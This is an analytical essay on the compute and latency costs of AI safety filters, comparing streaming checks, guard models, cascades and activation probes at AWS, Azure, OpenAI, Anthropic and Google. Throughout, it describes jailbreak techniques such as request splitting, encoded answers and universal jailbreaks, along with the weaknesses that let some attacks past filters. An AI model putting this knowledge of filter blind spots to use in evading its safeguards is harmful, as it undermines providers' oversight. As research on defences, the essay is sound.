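A filter that checks the finished answer has the full context, but if the provider holds the answer until the check is complete, the user sees nothing for 14 seconds. Most of that wait comes from not streaming the answer. When an agent passes its output to another program, which needs the full output anyway, the filter adds only 0.8 seconds.

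If the check runs after the user receives the answer, the user notices no delay. The provider can still withdraw the answer, stop the conversation or suspend the account, but the user may already have copied the text. Checking afterwards therefore works better for harms that build up over many requests than for a single dangerous recipe.

### What cloud providers do by default

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers both kinds of streaming check in Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. In the default synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds back one or more pieces of the answer until it has applied the customer's policies to them. AWS says this adds delay but improves accuracy. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends the text while the check is still running. The customer chooses the mode with an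 optional setting, which AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists as "sync" or "async".

AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for one of Bedrock's streaming interfaces. At that interval, a 500-token answer of about 2,000 characters would need 40 checks. Customers can set a longer interval, which means fewer checks on larger pieces of text.

Microsoft's Azure cloud also holds text back by default. According to Azure documentation quoted in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the service collects the output in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and then either returns the text or blocks it with an error. To a user, the response can seem to hang after the first chunk. AI SDK's developer help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists the same complaint of slow output in big chunks, and passes on users' advice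 to switch to the asynchronous filter.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and for any application that can't remove text once it is on the screen. It recommends the asynchronous filter where low delay is critical. With the default settings on either cloud, responses are delayed, but users don't see text before the filter has checked it.

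API7, which makes gateway software that passes requests between applications and models, lets customers limit how long a request waits for Bedrock's safety filter to respond. Its example sets the limit at 2 seconds. Customers also choose whether a request is blocked or let through if the filter fails or runs out of time. Blocking causes wrong refusals when the filter is slow, even if it is accurate, while letting requests through leaves the model unprotected when the filter is slow or broken.

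### Small encoders

The fastest separate filters are small encoders. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass and outputs numbers instead of writing tokens, so it has no decode phase. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter of this kind in three stages:

1. A short program looks for disguised text, such as a request encoded in Base64, and decodes it.
2. An encoder with 33 million parameters turns the request into a list of 384 numbers.
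3. A simple classifier turns the list into a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the request if this is 0.25 or more.

Per token, the encoder needs less than a thousandth of the computation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a Tesla T4, an older and inexpensive Nvidia chip, the encoder took 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier another 2 when handling one request at a time. The paper's headline delay of 37.6 milliseconds is the sum of these two times. With the overhead of a running system, the three quickest versions took 53 to 70 milliseconds on average, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least around 285 to 464 milliseconds, depending on the version. A provider that blocked every request still waiting after 280 milliseconds would wrongly refuse about one in a hundred just because they were slow.

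At its threshold of 0.25, the filter missed all 60 examples of DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking template. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, but a lower threshold can also block more harmless requests.

One version, based on logistic regression, caught 94.7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. About half the test prompts were harmful, a higher share than in real traffic. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would block about 95 harmful requests and 5,400 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. To bring that down to half, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

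Even the 5.4% is uncertain, because the study's results on harmless prompts are hard to reconcile. Ahmed and colleagues report that about 5% of the prompts flagged by the filter's most accurate version were harmless. They also report that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.03, which would mean that this version flagged none of them at the normal threshold.

### Guard models that write a label

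A guard model is a language model trained to classify text. It usually has billions of parameters and outputs its verdict as tokens. Prefill processes the input quickly, so the delay depends heavily on the length of the verdict. In tests by Liu and colleagues, which processed eight inputs at a time, Llama Guard 3 generated 3 tokens and took 29 milliseconds per input. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B generated 12 tokens and took 64 milliseconds, and Roblox Guard 1.0 generated 54 tokens and took 244 milliseconds.

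Shortening the verdict makes these models about as fast as the encoders. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) limited several guards to two output tokens on one H100 chip. The median delay was 22 milliseconds for WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and 28 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 (12 billion).

A guard can also write its label first and explain it afterwards. Protect, a guard from FutureAGI, gave its label after a median of 65 milliseconds and finished its explanation after 653. The system can act on the label immediately and store the explanation for later review. But the explanation can't improve the decision, because the guard has already made it.

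### Guard models that reason first

GuardReasoner writes its reasons before the label so that they can inform the decision. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) compared it with Llama Guard 3 on ten tests. The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard catches, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. GuardReasoner-8B scored 83.8 and Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6.

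The eight-point gap overstates what the written reasons contribute, because the two models also learned from different data. Liu and colleagues provide a closer comparison by training GuardReasoner-8B further to write only labels. The resulting model's average F1 score was 83.0, compared with 84.0 for the original, and each check took 68 milliseconds instead of 792. This model had already learned from written reasons, so the comparison shows only that it could stop writing them while losing one point.

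Avinash and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways. On text, the version that wrote only labels detected violations better than the version that reasoned first in all four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to override the model's instructions. For privacy violations, the F1 score was 69 with labels only and 61 with reasoning first. From reading the outputs, they suspect that reasoning sometimes led the model to speculative conclusions.

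Latent reasoning is meant to keep the benefit of written reasoning without the delay. The software feeds the model's internal state from one pass directly into the next as input, without choosing a token. Training starts with written reasons and replaces them step by step with these internal states.

Sai and colleagues' CoLaGuard always makes six such passes and then writes its labels. On one H100, it was 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner (342 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,408), with practically the same F1 score. RealGuard, by Liu and colleagues, stops as soon as the model's estimated probability of having finished exceeds 0.7. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 passes and took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and its F1 score was one point higher.

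The drawback is that nobody can read the internal states, so RealGuard has a second, smaller model that writes an explanation on request. This takes another 245 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues caution that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the guard reached its decision. In one example, the guard passed an answer that falsely stated that the heart drug digoxin can't be fatal, and the explanation described the answer as factual.

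### Which delays can be compared

Both studies timed three of the same models, and the results are far apart.

| Guard with 8 billion parameters | Liu and colleagues, eight inputs at a time | Sai and colleagues, one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (label only) | 29 ms | 111 ms |
| CoLaGuard (latent reasoning) | 59 ms | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner (written reasons) | 792 ms | 4,408 ms |

Liu and colleagues do not name their GPU, but the batch size probably explains much of the difference. At 16-bit precision, an H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read 8 billion parameters once, so GuardReasoner's 285 tokens would take at least 1.4 seconds, regardless of how many inputs are processed together. The 792-millisecond figure makes sense if it is the time for the whole batch divided by eight. In that case, a user would wait about 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner and 0.45 seconds for RealGuard, much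 closer to the delays that Sai and colleagues measured. A newer chip or smaller number format could also explain part of the difference.

Ratios within one study are safer to use. GuardReasoner took 13.5 times as long as CoLaGuard in one study and 12.9 times as long in the other. Differences of a few milliseconds mean little even within a study. Liu and colleagues' label-only model took 68 milliseconds and RealGuard took 57, even though the label-only model wrote about as many tokens as RealGuard and made no extra passes.

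Delay comparisons that use figures from other sources are the least reliable. Chen lists guards that write out a label, such as WildGuard, at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, about ten or more times the 22-millisecond median that Avinash and colleagues measured. Ahmed and colleagues compare their own measurements on a T4 with a figure of 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. A guard's delay depends on the chip, the serving software, the batch size and the number of tokens it writes, so a claim that one filter is several times faster than another is reliable only if all four match or there is a good reason why they differ.

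### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI checks part of its traffic with Safety Reasoner, an internal filter that reasons in writing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the filter and announces the release of two open-weight models that work the same way, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one fits on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed.

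To make an ordinary classifier, a developer collects thousands of examples, labels them according to a policy and trains the classifier on them. The classifier learns the policy only from these examples, so the developer has to retrain the classifier if the policy changes.

Each time Safety Reasoner runs, it receives the written policy and the text to be judged. It reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI changes what the filter blocks by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. Staff can also read the reasoning to see why the filter blocked something.

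This flexibility is useful when OpenAI releases a new model and does not yet know how people will misuse it. OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and gives the filter a relatively large amount of computation, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks. A strict policy probably causes more wrong refusals in the first weeks, but OpenAI can correct them sooner if the filter reads its policy at run time.

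Running such a filter on everything would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI reduces the delay and expense in two ways. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out text on the subject. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, even if they also flag much harmless text. Safety Reasoner then reviews only the flagged text and sorts it into detailed categories, which determine how the system responds. In some cases, Safety Reasoner also runs asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting and OpenAI can step in if the review finds a problem. For images and the video generator Sora 2, it instead checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time.

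Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, which is the overhead of about 19% calculated above. OpenAI reports only this maximum and doesn't give a figure for a typical product. The 16% covers only the reasoning, so the small classifiers and any other safeguards add more compute. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it counts operations or chip time, which can differ widely for a filter that writes long reasoning.

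A longer policy also takes more computation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the open models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but seem to work best with 400 to 600. To check a 1,500-token conversation, a model reads 11,500 tokens with a 10,000-token policy and 2,000 with a 500-token policy. Reusing the policy's KV cache saves most of the extra arithmetic but not the memory. Developers can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the guide advises them to send the model only ambiguous cases.

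Even with the added computation and delay, the filter does not always give better verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts a verdict as correct only if it is right on every policy.

| Model | Right on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
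| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |

The scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 88% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would score about 53%. The training raised the larger open model's score by 14 points, while the difference in size between the two open models accounts for less than three points.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Results on ToxicChat, a public test made from real users' messages to a chatbot, are consistent with this. Safety Reasoner had an F1 score of 81.3, and the two open models scored 79 to 80. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which writes only a short label, scored 83.0. The two sets of tests used different instructions, so a two-point gap between them is weak evidence that one model is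 better. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's score fell by 14 points, to 69.2, under a stricter reading of its own labels that counts borderline material as harmful. This drop shows how much the score depends on where the policy draws the line. OpenAI can move that line for Safety Reasoner by editing the policy document.

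## How cascades and probes made filters cheaper

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner judges only the text that smaller classifiers flag, but in some launches it used up to 16% of total compute. Anthropic has published figures for four versions of its filter, and the last uses about 1/29 as much computation as the first. Some of that saving came from arranging classifiers in a cascade, some from a linear probe, and a large part from newer models.

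### The 2025 version

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets around a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense with two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Both are based on a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed, such as rules that permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude used these rules to generate many example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. To cover a new kind of attack, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples.

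Anthropic tested the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the model's compute. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too small an increase to rule out chance.

People find attacks that a fixed set of prompts misses. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past at least one question, four got past all eight, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for many questions.

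### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. Some attackers split a request into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who knew the request. The output classifier did not have the request, so it could miss the connection.

These tricks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find tricks that lower the score less.

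Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, a single model that first checks the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens. It reads each batch together with the request, which it keeps cached. The exchange classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, but the earlier output classifier was even smaller, so the change raised the filter's compute by half. Two later designs reduced that compute.

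| Filter | Compute (first design = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute column compares the filters with each other, not with the model they guard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the last design's overhead at roughly 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4. This agrees with the 2025 measurement, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The overhead would be higher on a smaller model, because the same filter would add a larger percentage to the model's compute. In live traffic the last design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a cheaper line than Opus, so its overhead there was probably above 1%.

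### What a cascade saves

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share r of exchanges reaches the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + r × c₂

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade is an internal model that uses about a third as much compute as the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage passes about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage's compute per check, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the compute needed to check everything with the second stage alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute.

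That is a 2.3-fold saving, but the table shows a 5.4-fold fall, from 150 to 27.8. The rest came from replacing Haiku 3.5 with a newer model and from more efficient serving software. Cunningham and colleagues credit these changes alone with a threefold cut. Together with the cascade, that would make a 6.9-fold fall, more than the table shows, so some of the rounded inputs must be off. The formula fits the totals for both the cascade and the probe design if the newer classifier would cost about 64 on the table's scale when checking everything, a 2.3-fold cut from 150. Whether their cut was threefold or 2.3-fold, the newer model and software saved at least as much as the cascade.

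A wrong flag from the first stage triggers a second check, not a refusal. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could therefore set its first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks along with many harmless requests. The second stage checked about 280 requests for each one that the cascade refused.

However, the average cost can never fall below c₁, the cost of the first stage. Halving the share of escalated traffic from 10% to 5% would lower the average only from 0.43 to 0.38. To save much more, Anthropic needed a far cheaper first stage.

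### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A standard function turns the score z into a probability of harm, which is above 50% when z is positive. The probe needs no forward pass of its own because the main model has already computed the activations.

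Anthropic's probe uses the activations of every layer. With one multiplication and one addition per activation,

operations per token = 2 × layers × width

where the width is the number of activations per layer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B. They give it 46 layers and a width of 4,096, and arrive at about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations by the 2N rule.

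The layer count and the width are both wrong. The model's configuration file, which a user posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The figure of 46 layers may come from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has that many according to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the right numbers, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The small classifier then needs 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, not 21,000 times, so the conclusion still holds. The probe adds about 0.001% to the 54 billion operations that Gemma performs per token.

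**Smoothing.** A probe that scores every token will sometimes give a harmless one a high score. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores +8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the probe doesn't flag the text. If all 16 score +1, the average is +1 and it does. Anthropic tried several window sizes and found that about 16 worked best. In use, the software keeps a running average instead,

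new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This requires storing only one number between tokens.

**The weighted loss.** During streaming, the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but each training example has just one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward "harmful" on that paragraph in one example and "harmless" in the other, and it would settle near 50%. Anthropic instead gives the position t in the text the weight

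weight of t = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ sum of exp(z̄) over all positions

where z̄ is the smoothed score. Positions with high scores therefore count most.

If the probe scores the 100 opening positions of a harmful answer at −4 and the 10 dangerous ones at +3, the opening has less than 1% of the total weight, so training hardly penalizes the probe for scoring it as harmless. If a harmless answer has 109 positions at −4 and one at +3, that false alarm has 91% of the weight, and training penalizes it heavily. This suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

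Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the filter. The training data included no attempts by these people. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats in a public collection. The probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, fewer than the cascade's first-stage model and almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It missed more attacks without the smoothing or the weighting, or with activations from fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

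### The probe on live traffic

In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier examines the exchange too, and the filter combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the classifier and the probe helps because they make different mistakes. The classifier uses the text, while the probe uses the main model's internal state. On the 7,000 exchanges, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with a second text classifier's, and adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks more than adding the second text classifier did.

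In December 2025, Anthropic ran the design on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, in which the filter records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the average compute is about 0.055 × c₂. That is an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43 × c₂ and an eighteenth of what running the classifier on all traffic would use. In the offline test, a similar combination had outperformed the classifier with a hundredth of the compute, but a reduction that large would require sending only about 1% of traffic to the classifier.

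The filter flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of these were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which had a rate of 0.38% in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design, which refused 0.073% of live requests in the paper's measurements. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused fewer requests than the final design. The cascade refused 0.036%, though Anthropic measured it in a different period from the final design.

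### How hard the filters are to break

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack all four designs, with rewards of up to $35,000. It counted a serious failure when a single attack strategy got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, calculated assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

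| Filter | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final design the most robust of the four, but the ranges for all four failure rates overlap. If the first and final designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favorable to the final one would occur about 15% of the time. One more failure would have doubled the final design's failure rate, making it higher than the rates of the two designs before it.

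There is better evidence that judging the answer together with the question helps. The three designs that do so had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that does not. A difference this large in their favor would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave participants practice questions with grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer designs look weaker than they are. But the final design faced fewer than a third as many queries as the first.

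Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the first design, one for the exchange classifier and none for the last two designs. But experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in such a program is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The tests support the claim that the final design is much cheaper and do not suggest that it is easier to break, but they are too small to establish that it is harder to break.

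### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because attackers' requests closely resemble those from people defending a system. The probes in the study check only the request, not the answer.

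The main problem was long inputs, since a request to Gemini can contain a million tokens, including entire codebases. If a probe averages its scores over 900,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. Using the highest running average instead finds the passage, but a long text has many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

The researchers chose a probe that calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that training has marked as informative, and keeps the highest average. The table compares it with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge each request.

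| Filter | Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | Long harmless requests wrongly flagged | Attacks missed in long requests | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

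Like Anthropic's probe, the second probe keeps a running average, but it uses a single layer and lacks the weighted loss, so its false alarms don't show how well Anthropic's would perform. The chosen probe was trained only on short requests. Training another type of probe on long requests gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The chosen probe missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

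Google's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results at every level of cost.

Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, presents the 8% and the fiftieth as one result. But by the cascade formula, sending 8% of requests to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as sending them all. A fiftieth of the cost would mean sending about 2%, unless the requests sent on are much shorter than average. The saving is large either way, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error ranges of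 most settings overlap.

### Cascades that start on a CPU

A provider without access to a model's activations can't use a probe, but it can still make the first stage cheap. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that run on an ordinary processor (CPU) and classify a request only by the words and groups of letters it contains. The table gives their estimates for several filters that check requests one at a time.

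| Filter | Runs on | Delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba (130 million parameters) | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

LightGBM costs less than half as much as Mamba but takes twice as long, because an hour on a CPU is much cheaper than an hour on a GPU. These costs are rough estimates that combine rental rates for smaller machines with delays measured on larger ones. Batching would narrow the gap by lowering the cost of the GPU models.

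The CPU classifiers were about as accurate as the GPU models on the kinds of attack they had been trained on. The researchers then built GuardChain, a three-stage cascade. A list of text patterns catches obvious cases, LightGBM classifies the rest, and Mamba handles those where LightGBM's confidence is low. On familiar attacks, LightGBM settled 80% of requests and only 1.9% reached the GPU.

But the cascade was less accurate than LightGBM alone, with an F1 score of 91 instead of 97. The pattern list, a first stage whose decisions were final, must have caused most of the loss, because LightGBM with the list but without Mamba also scored only 91.

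Unfamiliar attacks caused a bigger problem. When the test attacks came from collections that the classifiers had not trained on, the first two stages labelled 2,307 of 3,196 (72%) as harmless. Mamba recovered 397 of these, but the other 1,910, or 60% of the attacks, got through. Majhi and colleagues describe the 2,307 as confident mistakes that never reach the GPU, which can't be true of the 397 that Mamba recovered. The words in a new attack may not appear in the training data, in which case nothing in the prompt lowers LightGBM's confidence that it is harmless.

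Mamba alone caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, but the test was unbalanced, with only 100 harmless requests. Mamba's reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 40 of them. The paper's cost estimate for the cascade on these attacks, $3.58 per million requests, is too low because it counts only one stage per request. A request that reaches Mamba has already gone through LightGBM, so the cascade formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15. Using Mamba for every request would therefore cost 1.6 times as much as the cascade, rather than 1.9 times.

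Widening the range of scores that count as unsure would send more attacks to the GPU, but it would also cost more. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) instead adds a second probe that estimates how much the expensive model would improve the decision on each input, and escalates the inputs with the largest estimated improvement. The provider can set a target for either the share of traffic escalated or the level of safety, and the method comes with a statistical guarantee for that target. This rule could catch some of the first probe's confident mistakes if the second probe can identify when the first is likely to be wrong.

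### Delay and upkeep

A probe requires so few operations that it should add almost no delay. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports 4 milliseconds for a probe that used activations from a forward pass already under way. The same probe took 26 milliseconds when it needed its own pass, and three separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds.

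The probe figures come from a laptop GPU and small models, mostly of about a billion parameters, while the guard models ran on a faster desktop GPU. The figures are also for a single check of a request. If a probe took 4 milliseconds at every decode step, a model writing 40 tokens a second (one every 25 milliseconds) would slow down by about 14%. Nearly all of the 4 milliseconds must be software overhead, because the arithmetic itself takes far less time. Tools such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which runs probes inside the serving software and can stop a response midway, are meant for repeated checks during generation.

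The probe was also less accurate than the best guard models. When each filter was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the probe caught 80% of harmful ones on average, compared with 93% for Llama Guard 3 and 99.6% for WildGuard. Google's ShieldGemma, the slowest of the three guards, caught only 30%. The test included no disguised attacks.

A probe also needs upkeep, which the count of operations doesn't include. Its weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that providers routinely change their models, such as by training them further or storing the parameters at lower precision to save money. Llorente-Saguer's results show that the effect varies widely. A probe fitted to the base version of a small Gemma 3 model caught only 17.5% of harmful requests on the version trained to follow instructions,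 compared with 75% for a probe fitted to that version. In the three other model families, the loss was at most about seven percentage points.

Fitting a new probe takes little data, since this one needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The provider still has to retest the probe after each update, and a filter for live traffic needs much more testing than a research probe.

The total cost of monitoring also depends on how much providers choose to check. *Exstill* reports that, in addition to filtering for misuse, OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model itself is misbehaving whenever external users run it with software tools. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring takes significant compute.

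## What long reasoning changes for safety filters

The cascades and probes described above check one exchange at a time. A reasoning model may think for 20 seconds before it answers, which makes a filter's delay easier to hide but gives the filter more text to process. An agent may make hundreds of calls to the model in one task, which gives the filter more chances to interrupt harmless work. The reasoning can also help a filter, because it may show what the model intends.

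### Hiding the delay behind the thinking

Suppose one reply starts after half a second and another after 20 seconds of thinking. The provider checks each request with a filter that takes either 60 or 800 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues measured roughly 60 milliseconds for a filter with latent reasoning and roughly 800 for one that writes out its reasons. The table shows the time until the first word of the answer.

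| Check of the request | Short reply | Reply after long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ms, before the model starts | 0.56 s | 20.06 s |
| 800 ms, before the model starts | 1.3 s | 20.8 s |
| 60 ms, while the model works | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| 800 ms, while the model works | 0.8 s | 20 s |

If the slow check runs before the model starts, the short reply takes 2.6 times as long, but the long one takes only 4% longer. If the check runs while the model thinks, it adds no time to the long reply. The filter needs the same computation in every case. When the filter blocks a request, little of the main model's work is wasted, because a model that writes 40 tokens a second produces only 32 thinking tokens in the 0.8 seconds the check takes.

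Safety checks on what a model writes after thinking, such as the visible answer or an agent's next action, can't run during the thinking, so the thinking time doesn't hide their delay. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier judges each risky action before it runs, while file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier. If 200 actions each had to wait for a check, the task would take 160 seconds longer at 0.8 seconds per check, or 12 seconds longer at 60 milliseconds per check.

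OpenAI avoids this wait with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by running the misbehavior monitor while the agent works. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### More text to judge

By the 2N rule, a guard model's compute overhead is

overhead = (guard's parameters ÷ main model's active parameters) × (tokens the guard reads ÷ tokens the main model processes)

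The earlier billing example had a 1,000-token question, 8,000 thinking tokens and a 500-token answer. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, writes the reply and a guard with 8 billion parameters checks it.

| What the guard reads | Overhead without thinking | Overhead with 8,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, once | 16% | 2.6% |
| Question, any thinking and answer, once | 16% | 16% |
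| Everything so far, again after every 50 tokens | 139% | 1,541% |

A guard that doesn't read the thinking does the same amount of computation as before, while the main model does 6.3 times as much, so the overhead falls. If the guard reads the thinking too, its computation grows by the same factor as the main model's, and the overhead stays at 16%. If it also rereads everything from the beginning at each check, it makes 170 checks and reads about 900,000 tokens, which takes 15 times as much computation as generating the reply.

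Caching avoids the rereading and brings the overhead back to about 16%. The guard must then keep its own KV cache for the whole exchange and attend to a longer text with every token, so its memory use and computation per token grow with context, as they do in the main model. A linear probe needs no second cache and performs the same few operations on every token, so its share stays at about 0.001% in the Gemma example above.

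The percentages are based on operation counts. The guard's share of chip time is probably lower, because the guard processes the thinking in prefill, while the main model generates it in decode.

An agent's transcript grows with every step, so leaving text out of the safety filter's input saves more computation as the task goes on. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reads only the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results of earlier commands, which can include whole files. The classifier first gives a one-token verdict. It writes out its reasoning only if that verdict is to block, and by then almost the entire prompt is already cached.

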